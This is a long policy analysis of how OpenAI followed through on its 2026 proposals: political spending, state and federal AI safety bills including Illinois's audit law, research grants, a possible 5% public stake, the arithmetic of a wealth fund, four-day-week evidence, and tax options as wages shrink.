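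Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political giving by AI companies, executives and investors. This total is less useful here because it combines money for stricter rules with money against them. The report also names OpenAI among the donors, which OpenAI's June statement contradicts, at least for super PACs.

The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role. The evidence does not support that accusation, but it does show that the June statement left out Lehane's part in creating the super PAC, which readers needed to know to judge the claim of independence. The statement also criticised astroturfing, the practice of disguising paid advocacy as public opinion. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors had run fake accounts on X.

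Pressure from OpenAI's staff seems to have had more effect than outside criticism. Employees challenged Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May, and the public statement followed. Inc. (2026) reported that people who listed OpenAI as their employer had given about $220,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and another candidate. In July a group of employees said they would give more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future.

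Brockman also changed course. Leading the Future had said that he and his wife would give a second $25 million in early 2026, but they never gave it. In June he told staff on Slack that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to donate more, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. The change is real, but it falls short of Mowshowitz's test because Brockman stopped funding the super PAC without funding support for the paper's policies instead. Leading the Future also still had $50 million from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

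### What the money bought in November

Both AI networks became more cautious after the New York race. Sledge calculated that they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for".

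Leading the Future also failed in the competitive November race where it spent the most. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South. Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money the crypto and AI industries spent in competitive races backed losing candidates. Crypto accounted for much of that money, so her finding is only a rough guide to how the AI groups' candidates did.

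Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He was right about the results, which make Eth's imaginary politician a little freer to support regulation. But if a company's allies stop spending because it doesn't work, that is weaker evidence that the company supports regulation than if they stop because they want the regulation to pass.

### From a liability shield to audits in Illinois

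The clearest test of OpenAI's lobbying came in Illinois, where it at first did badly. Days after publishing the paper, OpenAI was backing SB 3444, a bill that would have protected AI developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, explains that the protection covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

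Under the bill, if a model had helped someone make a pathogen that killed 1,000 people, the victims' families would have had to prove that the developer was at least reckless, which is much harder than proving carelessness. The bill did not give developers this protection for smaller accidents, so suing over ten deaths might have been easier than suing over a thousand. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on AI liability bills, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed the bill.

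OpenAI told Wired in April that it supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. By mid-May the company had reversed itself. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". She said some people had mistaken OpenAI's silence on that provision for support.

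This explanation is hard to accept because the shield was the main thing the bill offered developers, and the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". But OpenAI's new position was much better. Along with Anthropic, it endorsed SB 315, a stronger bill that required outside audits. Transformer thought this was the first time OpenAI had supported such audits in a state bill.

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers will need a yearly audit from January 2028 by independent, competent auditors with no conflicts of interest. Neither California nor New York requires such audits. Developers must also run an anonymous channel for employees to report safety concerns, and must update those employees every month.

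The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass easily, whereas OpenAI's paper proposed that government develop common standards. Still, the law covers models that escape their developer's control, and it binds OpenAI whatever its future leaders think of it. Of everything OpenAI did after April, this comes closest to the costly action Calvin asked for.

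The endorsement also set OpenAI against Leading the Future's largest funders, because Andreessen and Horowitz's firm backs a group that opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. Leading the Future, a super PAC, then endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against the bill's sponsor. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after the legislature passed it.

### Federal rules and preemption

OpenAI took a similar position in Washington. On 2 June it published a blueprint for federal safety rules, the same week Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Farrell (2026), in *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, the two differed mainly on who should evaluate risks from frontier models. The White House put the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, in charge, while OpenAI wanted the civilian Center for AI Standards and Innovation to do it, in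 line with its April paper.

The choice matters because an intelligence agency works largely in secret, while a civilian body could publish its methods and work openly with outside auditors. Lehane said OpenAI would press the administration to change its mind. But Altman publicly praised the order, writing that it "gets the balance right", so any challenge OpenAI made to the White House seems to have been very mild.

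The June policy agenda makes firmer proposals. OpenAI wants Congress to require federal evaluations of the most capable models, create a system of independent assessors, and monitor progress towards AI that improves itself. It supports the California, New York and Illinois laws as a model for the country. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", because near-identical state laws would set a national standard before Congress did.

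OpenAI also supports federal preemption of state laws, but only if a comprehensive federal framework is already in place, and only for state laws that address the same frontier risks. This is much narrower than what Leading the Future and Build American AI sought in 2025, when they spent $10 million campaigning for federal law to override state AI laws.

Whether preemption fits the paper depends on what Congress would put in place of the state laws. A federal law with strong audits would extend Illinois's rule to the whole country, but a weaker law could cancel that rule before the first audit in 2028, and no state could restore it. OpenAI could remove the doubt by promising to oppose any federal bill with weaker audits than the ones it endorsed in Illinois. Its later appeal to Congress not to let the perfect become the enemy of the good suggests, if anything, that it might accept such a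 bill.

### Research grants and missing bills

OpenAI kept its promise to fund research. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, published in August 2026, announced 14 grants worth $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits. The projects run for six months, and results are due in 2027. OpenAI now described the 400 responses it received as answers to its call for proposals, so many were presumably grant applications rather than comments on the original paper.

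Some of the projects would fill gaps that critics had found:

- The conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute will link measures of job disruption to policy responses, which an adaptive safety net needs.
- The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when an entire occupation changes.
- The Tax Foundation will study how AI could shift income from wages to profits, and which taxes would still work.
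- The Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs that a self-improving AI system is out of control, and when companies should alert government.

Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, noted that the grant recipients come from across the political spectrum. This partly answers the worry that OpenAI would choose only friendly voices. But none of the recipients is a union, and no project summary mentions worker voice or a shorter working week. OpenAI also gave the Abundance Institute a grant to study how states can expand their power supply. Mowshowitz had named that institute as one of the groups OpenAI should be willing to antagonise.

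OpenAI's other launch promise was to host discussions at a workshop in Washington from May. In its June update, OpenAI reported on the inbox and the grants but not on any discussions at the workshop. It also did not mention the workshop when it announced the grants.

A larger sum comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of the company. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a commitment to invest at least $1 billion over a year in areas that include jobs, AI resilience and curing diseases. This would put the paper's call for long-term charitable giving into practice, and it is a thousand times the cash in the research grants. But the Foundation is spending the money on its own mission and has not pledged any of it to a public wealth fund.

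The economic half of the paper had no equivalent of SB 315. In its June agenda OpenAI names three state safety laws that it supports, but no bill on taxes, benefits or worker voice. It says it will work with policymakers on a "more ambitious" programme that "contemplates portable benefits, tax modernization, public wealth funds, and adaptive safety nets". These four items are headings from the April paper, and OpenAI promises only to keep discussing them.

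OpenAI's agenda omits two items from the April paper, a formal voice for workers in how employers use AI and the 32-hour week. The closest it comes to supporting union power is backing project labour agreements, which set pay and conditions on a construction site before work begins. These would help the electricians who build OpenAI's data centres, but not the office workers whose employers buy its software.

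### Calls to slow down

Altman later moved well beyond the paper on the pace of AI development. Three weeks after its release, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He went further in June, when he proposed a body that could coordinate a slowdown, and in November, when he called for limits on AI capability.

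These statements go further than the information-sharing network in the April paper, but they are also conditional. OpenAI would slow down if others did, and it would accept limits that every leading developer shared. That is a fair condition in a race, and OpenAI offered no commitment, even a conditional one, on taxes or the wealth fund. Still, it would have to give something up only if other developers agreed, or if Congress wrote the limits into law over their objections. The pause in parts of OpenAI's work after the July attack was a more direct sacrifice, though it followed an accident the company had caused.

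### The proposals one by one

By December 2026 OpenAI had treated its proposals very differently.

| Proposal | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of frontier models | Fought SB 1047 in 2024, endorsed Illinois's audit law in 2026 | Opposed, then acted on |
| Incident reporting | Fought it in SB 1047, then supported three state laws that include it | Opposed, then acted on |
| International coordination | Signed the EU code, made testing agreements with American and British institutes, proposed a stronger body | Acted on in part |
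| Mission-aligned governance | Its Foundation committed at least $1 billion to charitable work | Acted on for giving only |
| Right to AI | Offers a free version of ChatGPT, supports public spending on access and training | Acted on, mainly through its own product |
| Grid expansion | Promised to pay its own energy costs, supported special rates for data centres | Repeated in more detail |
| Containment playbooks | Listed them as an idea for the future, funded one related project | Only repeated |
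| Capital taxes, wealth fund, portable benefits, adaptive safety nets | Listed them in its agenda, funded research | Only repeated |
| Worker voice and the 32-hour week | Left them out of the June agenda and the research grants | Not repeated |
| Limits on government use of AI | Left them out of the June agenda, funded one project that touches on them | Not repeated |

For the remaining ideas, such as help for new businesses and tools to trace what AI systems produce, OpenAI mostly supports general programmes that few people oppose.

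The "opposed" entries all date from before the paper. OpenAI's worst action after it was backing the Illinois liability shield. This contradicted the spirit of the paper's safety proposals but none of its twenty ideas, because the paper never proposed liability. Critics who predicted that OpenAI would use the paper to block modest safety laws, as Leicht feared, were right about the first few weeks after publication but mostly wrong about the following months.

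Critics have a better case on the economic proposals. OpenAI could say in its defence that it had safety bills to endorse because state legislatures were already debating them, while nobody had written a bill for a national wealth fund like the one it suggested. But that defence does not cover portable benefits, on which Senator Mark Warner had introduced legislation years earlier, or the adaptive safety net, which works much like the unemployment bill that Senate Democrats introduced in October. Supporting the unemployment bill would cost OpenAI almost no money, but it would mean asking a Republican administration to spend more on the unemployed.

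## Whether the economic proposals would deliver what they promise

OpenAI has not endorsed a bill to enact its economic ideas, so nobody has had to put figures on them. Data from existing funds, workplace trials and tax research allow a rough test of the two most disputed ideas, the public wealth fund and the four-day week, and help to show which taxes could replace those on wages.

### How Alaska and Norway run their funds

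A public wealth fund needs a source of money, a rule for investing it and a rule for paying it out. Alaska and Norway started theirs with oil revenue.

| | Alaska | Norway | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties | The government's oil and gas revenue | Government and AI companies would settle it |
| Investments | Shares, bonds, property and private companies worldwide | Mostly foreign shares, with some bonds and property | AI companies and firms that adopt AI |
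| Yearly payout | About 5% of the fund's average value, split between residents and the state budget | About 3% of the fund's value, all to the state budget | Returns could go directly to citizens |
| Value per resident in 2025 | About $110,000 | About $350,000 | Unknown |

Both governments controlled a valuable resource that could not move abroad, and both have small populations. Even so, they had to wait. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* notes that Alaska created its fund in 1976 and first put money into it in 1977. Residents received their first dividend in 1982.

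Alaska is the closer model because it pays people directly. Its dividend does not seem to have stopped people working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), found no fall in overall employment, though more people worked part-time.

Alaska's dividend has been less secure than the fund that pays for it. The state constitution protects the money in the fund but does not guarantee residents a payment. The governor halved the dividend in 2016 to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled a year later that legislators could set the amount. In 2025 residents received $1,000, less than a third of what the older legal formula would have given them. Congress could likewise cut a national dividend whenever it needed money for something else.

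### Altman's offer of a 5% stake

Within three months of the launch, Altman was discussing how much AI companies might contribute to a fund. In early June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan for the public to own 50% of AI companies through a wealth fund. Altman then sought a meeting with Sanders, which the Associated Press called "perhaps a surprising private overture" (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). President Trump also liked the general idea, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026).

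On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the American government 5% of the company. Altman wanted every leading American developer to put 5% of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said the shares might go into "Trump accounts", government-backed investment accounts for children.

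This offer was more concrete than anything in the April paper. It was also the kind of conditional offer the paper lacked, since OpenAI hoped its competitors would join, though none had agreed to.

OpenAI might have got something in return for a government stake. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Patterson and Mallaby discussed the precedent of Intel, the chipmaker in which the government took a 10% stake in 2025. Mallaby said the commerce secretary then urged other technology companies to buy Intel's chips, and that Intel's share price rose by almost 400%. He suspects that Altman wanted similar backing before taking OpenAI public.

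If existing shareholders gave away 5% of OpenAI, they would break even once the company's value rose by about 5.3%, or $45 billion at its March valuation. One large government contract, or investors' belief that Washington would not let OpenAI fail, could plausibly raise it that much. The public would still own its shares, but it would have paid for them partly through contracts or by taking on the risk of a rescue.

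The law was another obstacle. Stan pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in AI companies. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the Intel stake argue that the government needs authorisation from Congress to become part-owner of a listed company.

The talks seem to have produced no deal so far. Neither OpenAI nor the administration had announced one by early December, and OpenAI was still looking for private investors.

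### What the shares would pay

OpenAI's last completed funding round, in March 2026, valued it at $852 billion. A 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of 340 million Americans. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year, a rate between those of the Norwegian and Alaskan funds, would give each person about $5 a year.

OpenAI's valuation may rise. In September the company sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors offered less than it hoped. Dina (2026) reported in October that the valuation had been cut to $1.25 trillion (*OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). OpenAI later cut the amount it wanted to $20 billion. It had secured about $11 billion by early November (*OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*, 2026). The $1.25 trillion valuation remains a target because the round was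 still incomplete on 1 December (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

| What the public owns | Value per person | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $184 | $7 |
| 50% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $1,838 | $74 |
| 5% of all listed American companies, at about $70 trillion | $10,294 | $412 |
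| A fund of $8.5 trillion | $25,000 | $1,000 |

Paying every American $1,000 a year would take $340 billion, so a fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $8.5 trillion. If the fund got all its money from 5% stakes in AI companies, those companies would have to be worth $170 trillion, more than twice the value of the American stock market. If the government instead saved $100 billion a year and earned 5% after inflation, it would need about 34 years to build the fund, with no payouts during that time.

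Even the $5 payment would be difficult to fund at first. OpenAI loses money and pays no dividend, so a fund that owned only OpenAI shares would have to sell some every year to pay citizens. Selling would be difficult until the company was listed, which OpenAI now expects in the first half of 2027. The fund would also have to sell shares to diversify, which OpenAI's proposal requires.

The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the offer "either based on hype or not nearly enough to cover the damage". The arithmetic supports the claim that it is not enough. If OpenAI grew to ten times its March value, its 5% would pay each person $50 a year, which would do almost nothing for someone who had lost a $60,000 salary.

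Altman's older idea, a yearly levy of shares worth 2.5% of large companies' value, would operate on a larger scale because it would apply across the whole economy and repeat every year. If those companies were worth $60 trillion, the levy would raise $1.5 trillion in the first year, or about $4,400 a person. But it would take roughly half of shareholders' expected return after inflation, and share prices would fall as soon as investors expected it to pass. A fund large enough to replace part of people's wages would therefore require a very heavy tax on capital.

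### Whether an indebted government should build a fund

Mowshowitz objected that a government with massive debts should not set up a wealth fund. Norway and Alaska saved money they did not immediately need, while the United States runs a large deficit and spends about $1 trillion a year on interest.

The strength of this objection depends on where the money comes from. If the government borrowed $1 trillion at 4.5% and bought shares that returned 7%, it would make $25 billion in an average year, or about $74 a person. But American shares lost more than half their value between 2007 and 2009. After such a fall, the fund would hold less than $500 billion, and the government would still owe $1 trillion, plus $45 billion a year in interest. Tax revenue would probably be falling at the same time.

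Shares return more than government bonds on average, largely because investors demand compensation for their greater risk. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, made this point in a 2003 report on federal investment in shares. A government that counts the extra return as free money ignores the risk it has passed to taxpayers.

Borrowing to invest could still help some people. In *Social Security Investment in Equities* (2003), Peter Diamond and John Geanakoplos argued that it can benefit households that own no shares, because it exposes them to a little of the risk that richer households already take for higher income. OpenAI wants its fund to reach the same people, whom it describes in a passage quoted by Noema as "those not invested in financial markets". This is a reasonable argument for spreading ownership, though doing so would not reduce the national debt.

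Donated shares are different because the government would not have to borrow to get them. It could sell a $42.6 billion stake and use the money to repay debt, saving about $1.9 billion a year in interest at 4.5%. If it kept the shares and they returned 7%, it would gain about $3 billion in an average year, but it could lose most of the stake if OpenAI failed. The difference is about $3 a person each year, so the national debt is a poor reason to refuse the shares, though it does justify not borrowing heavily to buy more.

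If a new tax finances the fund, every dollar in it could instead have repaid debt or gone directly to citizens, so the case for saving the money depends on how soon citizens will need it. If AI destroys many jobs within a few years, a fund that takes decades to grow will pay out too late to help most of the people affected.

### Whether citizens would come to depend on AI profits

Wilkins and Salvaggio worried that a fund would tie people's welfare to the fortunes of AI companies. Basing payments on the fund's average value over several years can soften the effect of a crash. If an $8.5 trillion fund paid out 4% of its average value over the previous five years, a 40% fall in share prices in the last year would cut each person's payment from $1,000 to $920. The payment would fall to $600 only if prices stayed down for five years. Norway's fund lost 14% in 2022 without causing a budget crisis,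 partly because the government spends only a small part of the fund each year.

Diversification would help less than it once would have. By late 2025 the ten largest companies made up about 40% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and most of them had invested heavily in AI. A fund that bought the whole American market would therefore depend a good deal on AI. Norway's rule of investing abroad would spread the risk, but it would weaken the fund's link to the American AI companies whose gains OpenAI wants to share.

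Even with the payout rule, voters who get part of their income from AI profits could still resist regulation that reduces those profits. The Financial Times reported on the 5% stake days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as Tom's Hardware noted. If a delay cut the company's March valuation by 10%, a 5% public stake would lose $4.3 billion in value. Each citizen's payout would fall by 50 cents a year, too little to change many votes. If everyone received $1,000 a year from a fund that owned only AI companies, the same 10% fall would eventually reduce each person's payout by $100 a year.

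OpenAI's proposal faces an awkward trade-off, because a fund large enough to matter to people is also large enough to affect how they vote. Diversifying the fund reduces this problem, since a fund with a tenth of its money in AI developers would lose only $10 a person, but citizens would also share less of the developers' gains.

Some evidence from tobacco suggests that governments can regulate an industry that pays them, but become much more protective when a penalty threatens the payments. Under a 1998 settlement, cigarette makers pay most American states every year, in amounts that depend partly on how many cigarettes they sell. The states continued to raise tobacco taxes and ban smoking indoors. But in 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might be unable to pay the states. Many state attorneys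 general then asked the court to reduce the bond.

### What the four-day-week trials found

The evidence for a four-day week looks stronger at first, because many companies have tried it. In the largest recent study, *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (2025), Wen Fan, Juliet Schor, Orla Kelly and a colleague followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six English-speaking countries. The organisations first reorganised their work to make it more efficient, then cut hours for six months without cutting pay. Staff reported less burnout, greater job satisfaction, and better mental and physical health. Staff at 12 comparison companies that kept their usual hours showed no such pattern. The improvement was largest among people whose own hours fell most, and was partly explained by better sleep and less fatigue.

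The most widely quoted business results come from a 2022 British trial of a shorter working week, which lasted six months and covered 61 companies with about 2,900 workers. When it ended, 56 of the companies kept the shorter week, and 54 still had it a year later. Resignations fell by 57%. Average working time fell by only about four hours, to 34 a week, so many people did not get a full 32-hour week.

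Fewer than half of the British companies in the trial supplied comparable revenue figures, and those that did reported an average rise of 1.4%. This is weak evidence that output did not suffer, though supporters sometimes cite it. British prices rose by about 4% over the same six months, so the companies may have sold slightly less after inflation. Revenue over a short period also depends on old contracts and customers' budgets, and the trial had no comparison group of similar companies.

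The larger problem is that the companies volunteered. A firm whose managers expect a shorter week to fail is unlikely to join a trial, and firms with slow meetings and flexible deadlines can save more time than a hospital or a bus company. Most of the British companies were small, and many did office work. The 12 comparison companies in the international study do not solve this, because researchers did not choose at random which firms would cut hours. Staff also knew that favorable survey answers might help them keep their extra day off.

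A Swedish experiment avoided some of these weaknesses. In 2005 and 2006, researchers randomly divided 33 public-sector workplaces into two groups and cut working time in one group by 25% at full pay for 18 months. In *The impact of reduced worktime on sleep and perceived stress* (2017), Helena Schiller and colleagues report that the staff on shorter hours slept better and felt less stress. But the workplaces received money to hire people to cover the missing hours, so the experiment doesn't show that staff can do the same work in less time.

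### A week that AI shortens

None of these trials tested whether employers would give workers the time that AI saves. Cutting a 40-hour week to 32 hours without losing output requires workers to produce 25% more per hour. The trial companies tried to get that increase from shorter meetings, fewer interruptions and better-rested staff. OpenAI expects it to come from software, which would also let employers use the gain for something other than shorter hours.

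An insurer with 100 clerks on $60,000 each might find that AI lets 80 of them do all the work. It could move everyone to 32 hours and keep its wage bill at $6 million, or dismiss 20 clerks and save $1.2 million a year. The government would have to pay the insurer about $12,000 a year for each clerk, less whatever the company saved through fewer resignations, to make the shorter week as attractive as the dismissals. OpenAI doesn't say how large its incentives would be. An employer that could sell more could also keep everyone at 40 hours and produce 25% more.

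Early research on what employers do with productivity gains from AI is not encouraging. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots in 2023 and 2024 saved about 3% of their time, roughly an hour and a quarter in a 40-hour week. The economists found no significant change in recorded hours and estimated that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers as higher pay.

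The time savings would probably be much larger today, because AI systems can now complete long tasks that those chatbots could not. The low share that reached workers may be a better guide to what happens when employers are free to decide. *AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), by Wei Jiang and colleagues, analysed American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer hours and had less leisure. When a tool makes an hour of work more valuable, employers and ambitious workers may both want more hours.

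AI will also save different amounts of time in different jobs. A team of analysts might get a day back each week while nurses on the same pay get an hour. A hospital ward that cut its nurses' week from 40 hours to 32 would need 25% more nurses to keep the same cover, and the money to pay them. Because OpenAI's proposal requires output to stay the same, office workers could get a shorter week while many people who do exhausting physical work do not.

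A shorter week at full pay does not help someone whose job disappears altogether. If AI reached what OpenAI calls superintelligence, software could do nearly all of an employee's work, so an employer might not care whether the employee worked 40 hours or 32. The full wage would then be a transfer from the owners to the worker, and the owners would have little reason to make it under a voluntary scheme.

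These gaps support OpenAI's choice to propose pilots before any permanent change. A useful pilot would recruit firms introducing similar AI systems and randomly select half of them for a subsidised 32-hour week. It would run for at least two years and measure dismissals and new hires as well as output and wellbeing. Unions' demand for shorter hours addresses a different weakness. The research suggests that employers would otherwise keep the gains, but a contract can oblige them to pass those gains on to workers.

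### Taxes when wages shrink

Payroll taxes supply about a third of federal revenue. Workers and their employers each pay 7.65% of wages. Most of the money goes to Social Security, which pays retirement and disability benefits, and the rest goes to Medicare, the health programme for older people. The Social Security part applies only to the first $184,500 of a worker's pay in 2026, so Social Security can collect less even when total wages don't fall, if pay moves from bookkeepers to highly paid engineers.

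If American employers cut wages by $100 billion and kept the savings as profit, the government would lose about $15 billion in payroll taxes and perhaps $13 billion in income tax. The employers' profits would rise by nearly $108 billion, because they would also save their half of the payroll tax. At the 21% corporate rate, they would owe almost $23 billion more. Shareholders would also pay some tax on dividends and share sales. Total revenue might therefore fall only a little, though deductions let many companies pay less than 21%.

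Social Security would lose $12.4 billion and gain almost nothing, because corporate tax goes into the general budget. Its retirement fund is already on course to run out in the early 2030s. OpenAI's warning is therefore right about programmes funded by payroll taxes, but less certain to hold for government revenue as a whole. Congress could fix part of the problem by moving money from the general budget into Social Security, as it did when it temporarily cut the payroll tax in 2011 and 2012.

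The shift OpenAI describes began before modern AI. Workers' share of the income that American businesses generate fell from about 64% in 2000 to about 54% in 2025. The tax system may have encouraged the shift. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at 25.5% to 33.5% and equipment and software at about 5%.

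Higher taxes on capital are the most direct way to tax money that goes to capital owners, but their design matters more than the rate. An investor owes tax on a capital gain only after selling, and heirs owe nothing on gains from before the owner's death, so a higher rate gives rich people more reason not to sell. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2021 that almost doubling the top rate to 39.6% would reduce revenue by $33 billion over ten years. If Congress also ended the exemption at death, the same increase would raise $113 billion. OpenAI suggests higher taxes on capital gains at the top without mentioning this exemption, so a legislator who followed its wording could end up with less revenue. The Decoder's summary of the plan also refers only to higher rates.

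A tax on automated labour would affect whether employers choose a person or a machine. In Mowshowitz's example, a bookkeeper costs $64,590 and an AI system costs $62,000, so a 4.2% tax on the system would remove the gap. For industrial robots, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculated in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) that the best rate for limiting inequality would be between 1% and 3.7%. AI could affect more jobs and justify a higher rate. But a tax of only a few percent would raise little money compared with payroll taxes, and officials would still have to define automated labour.

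A consumption tax would avoid that definition problem because it applies when people spend money, whether the money comes from wages, profits or old savings. It also does less to discourage investment. Poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so the tax would take a larger share from them, but the government could offset this by returning the money as equal payments. With a 5% tax and a $1,000 payment to each person, someone who spent $10,000 a year on taxed goods would pay $500 in tax and come out $500 ahead, while someone who spent $50,000 would pay $2,500 and end up $1,500 behind.

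Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), conclude that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue as AI replaces human labour, but they expect this to work only for a time. If AI systems eventually produced most of the economy's value and used a growing part of it to build more AI, human spending would become too small a tax base, and government would have to tax the AI systems or their owners directly. Their analysis supports both Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI should have considered consumption taxes and OpenAI's interest in capital for the more distant future that its paper describes.

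The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2024 that a 5% tax on a broad range of goods and services would raise more than $3 trillion over ten years, or an average of more than $300 billion a year. That is close to the $340 billion a year needed to pay every American $1,000. The payments could begin within a few years, without an $8.5 trillion fund.
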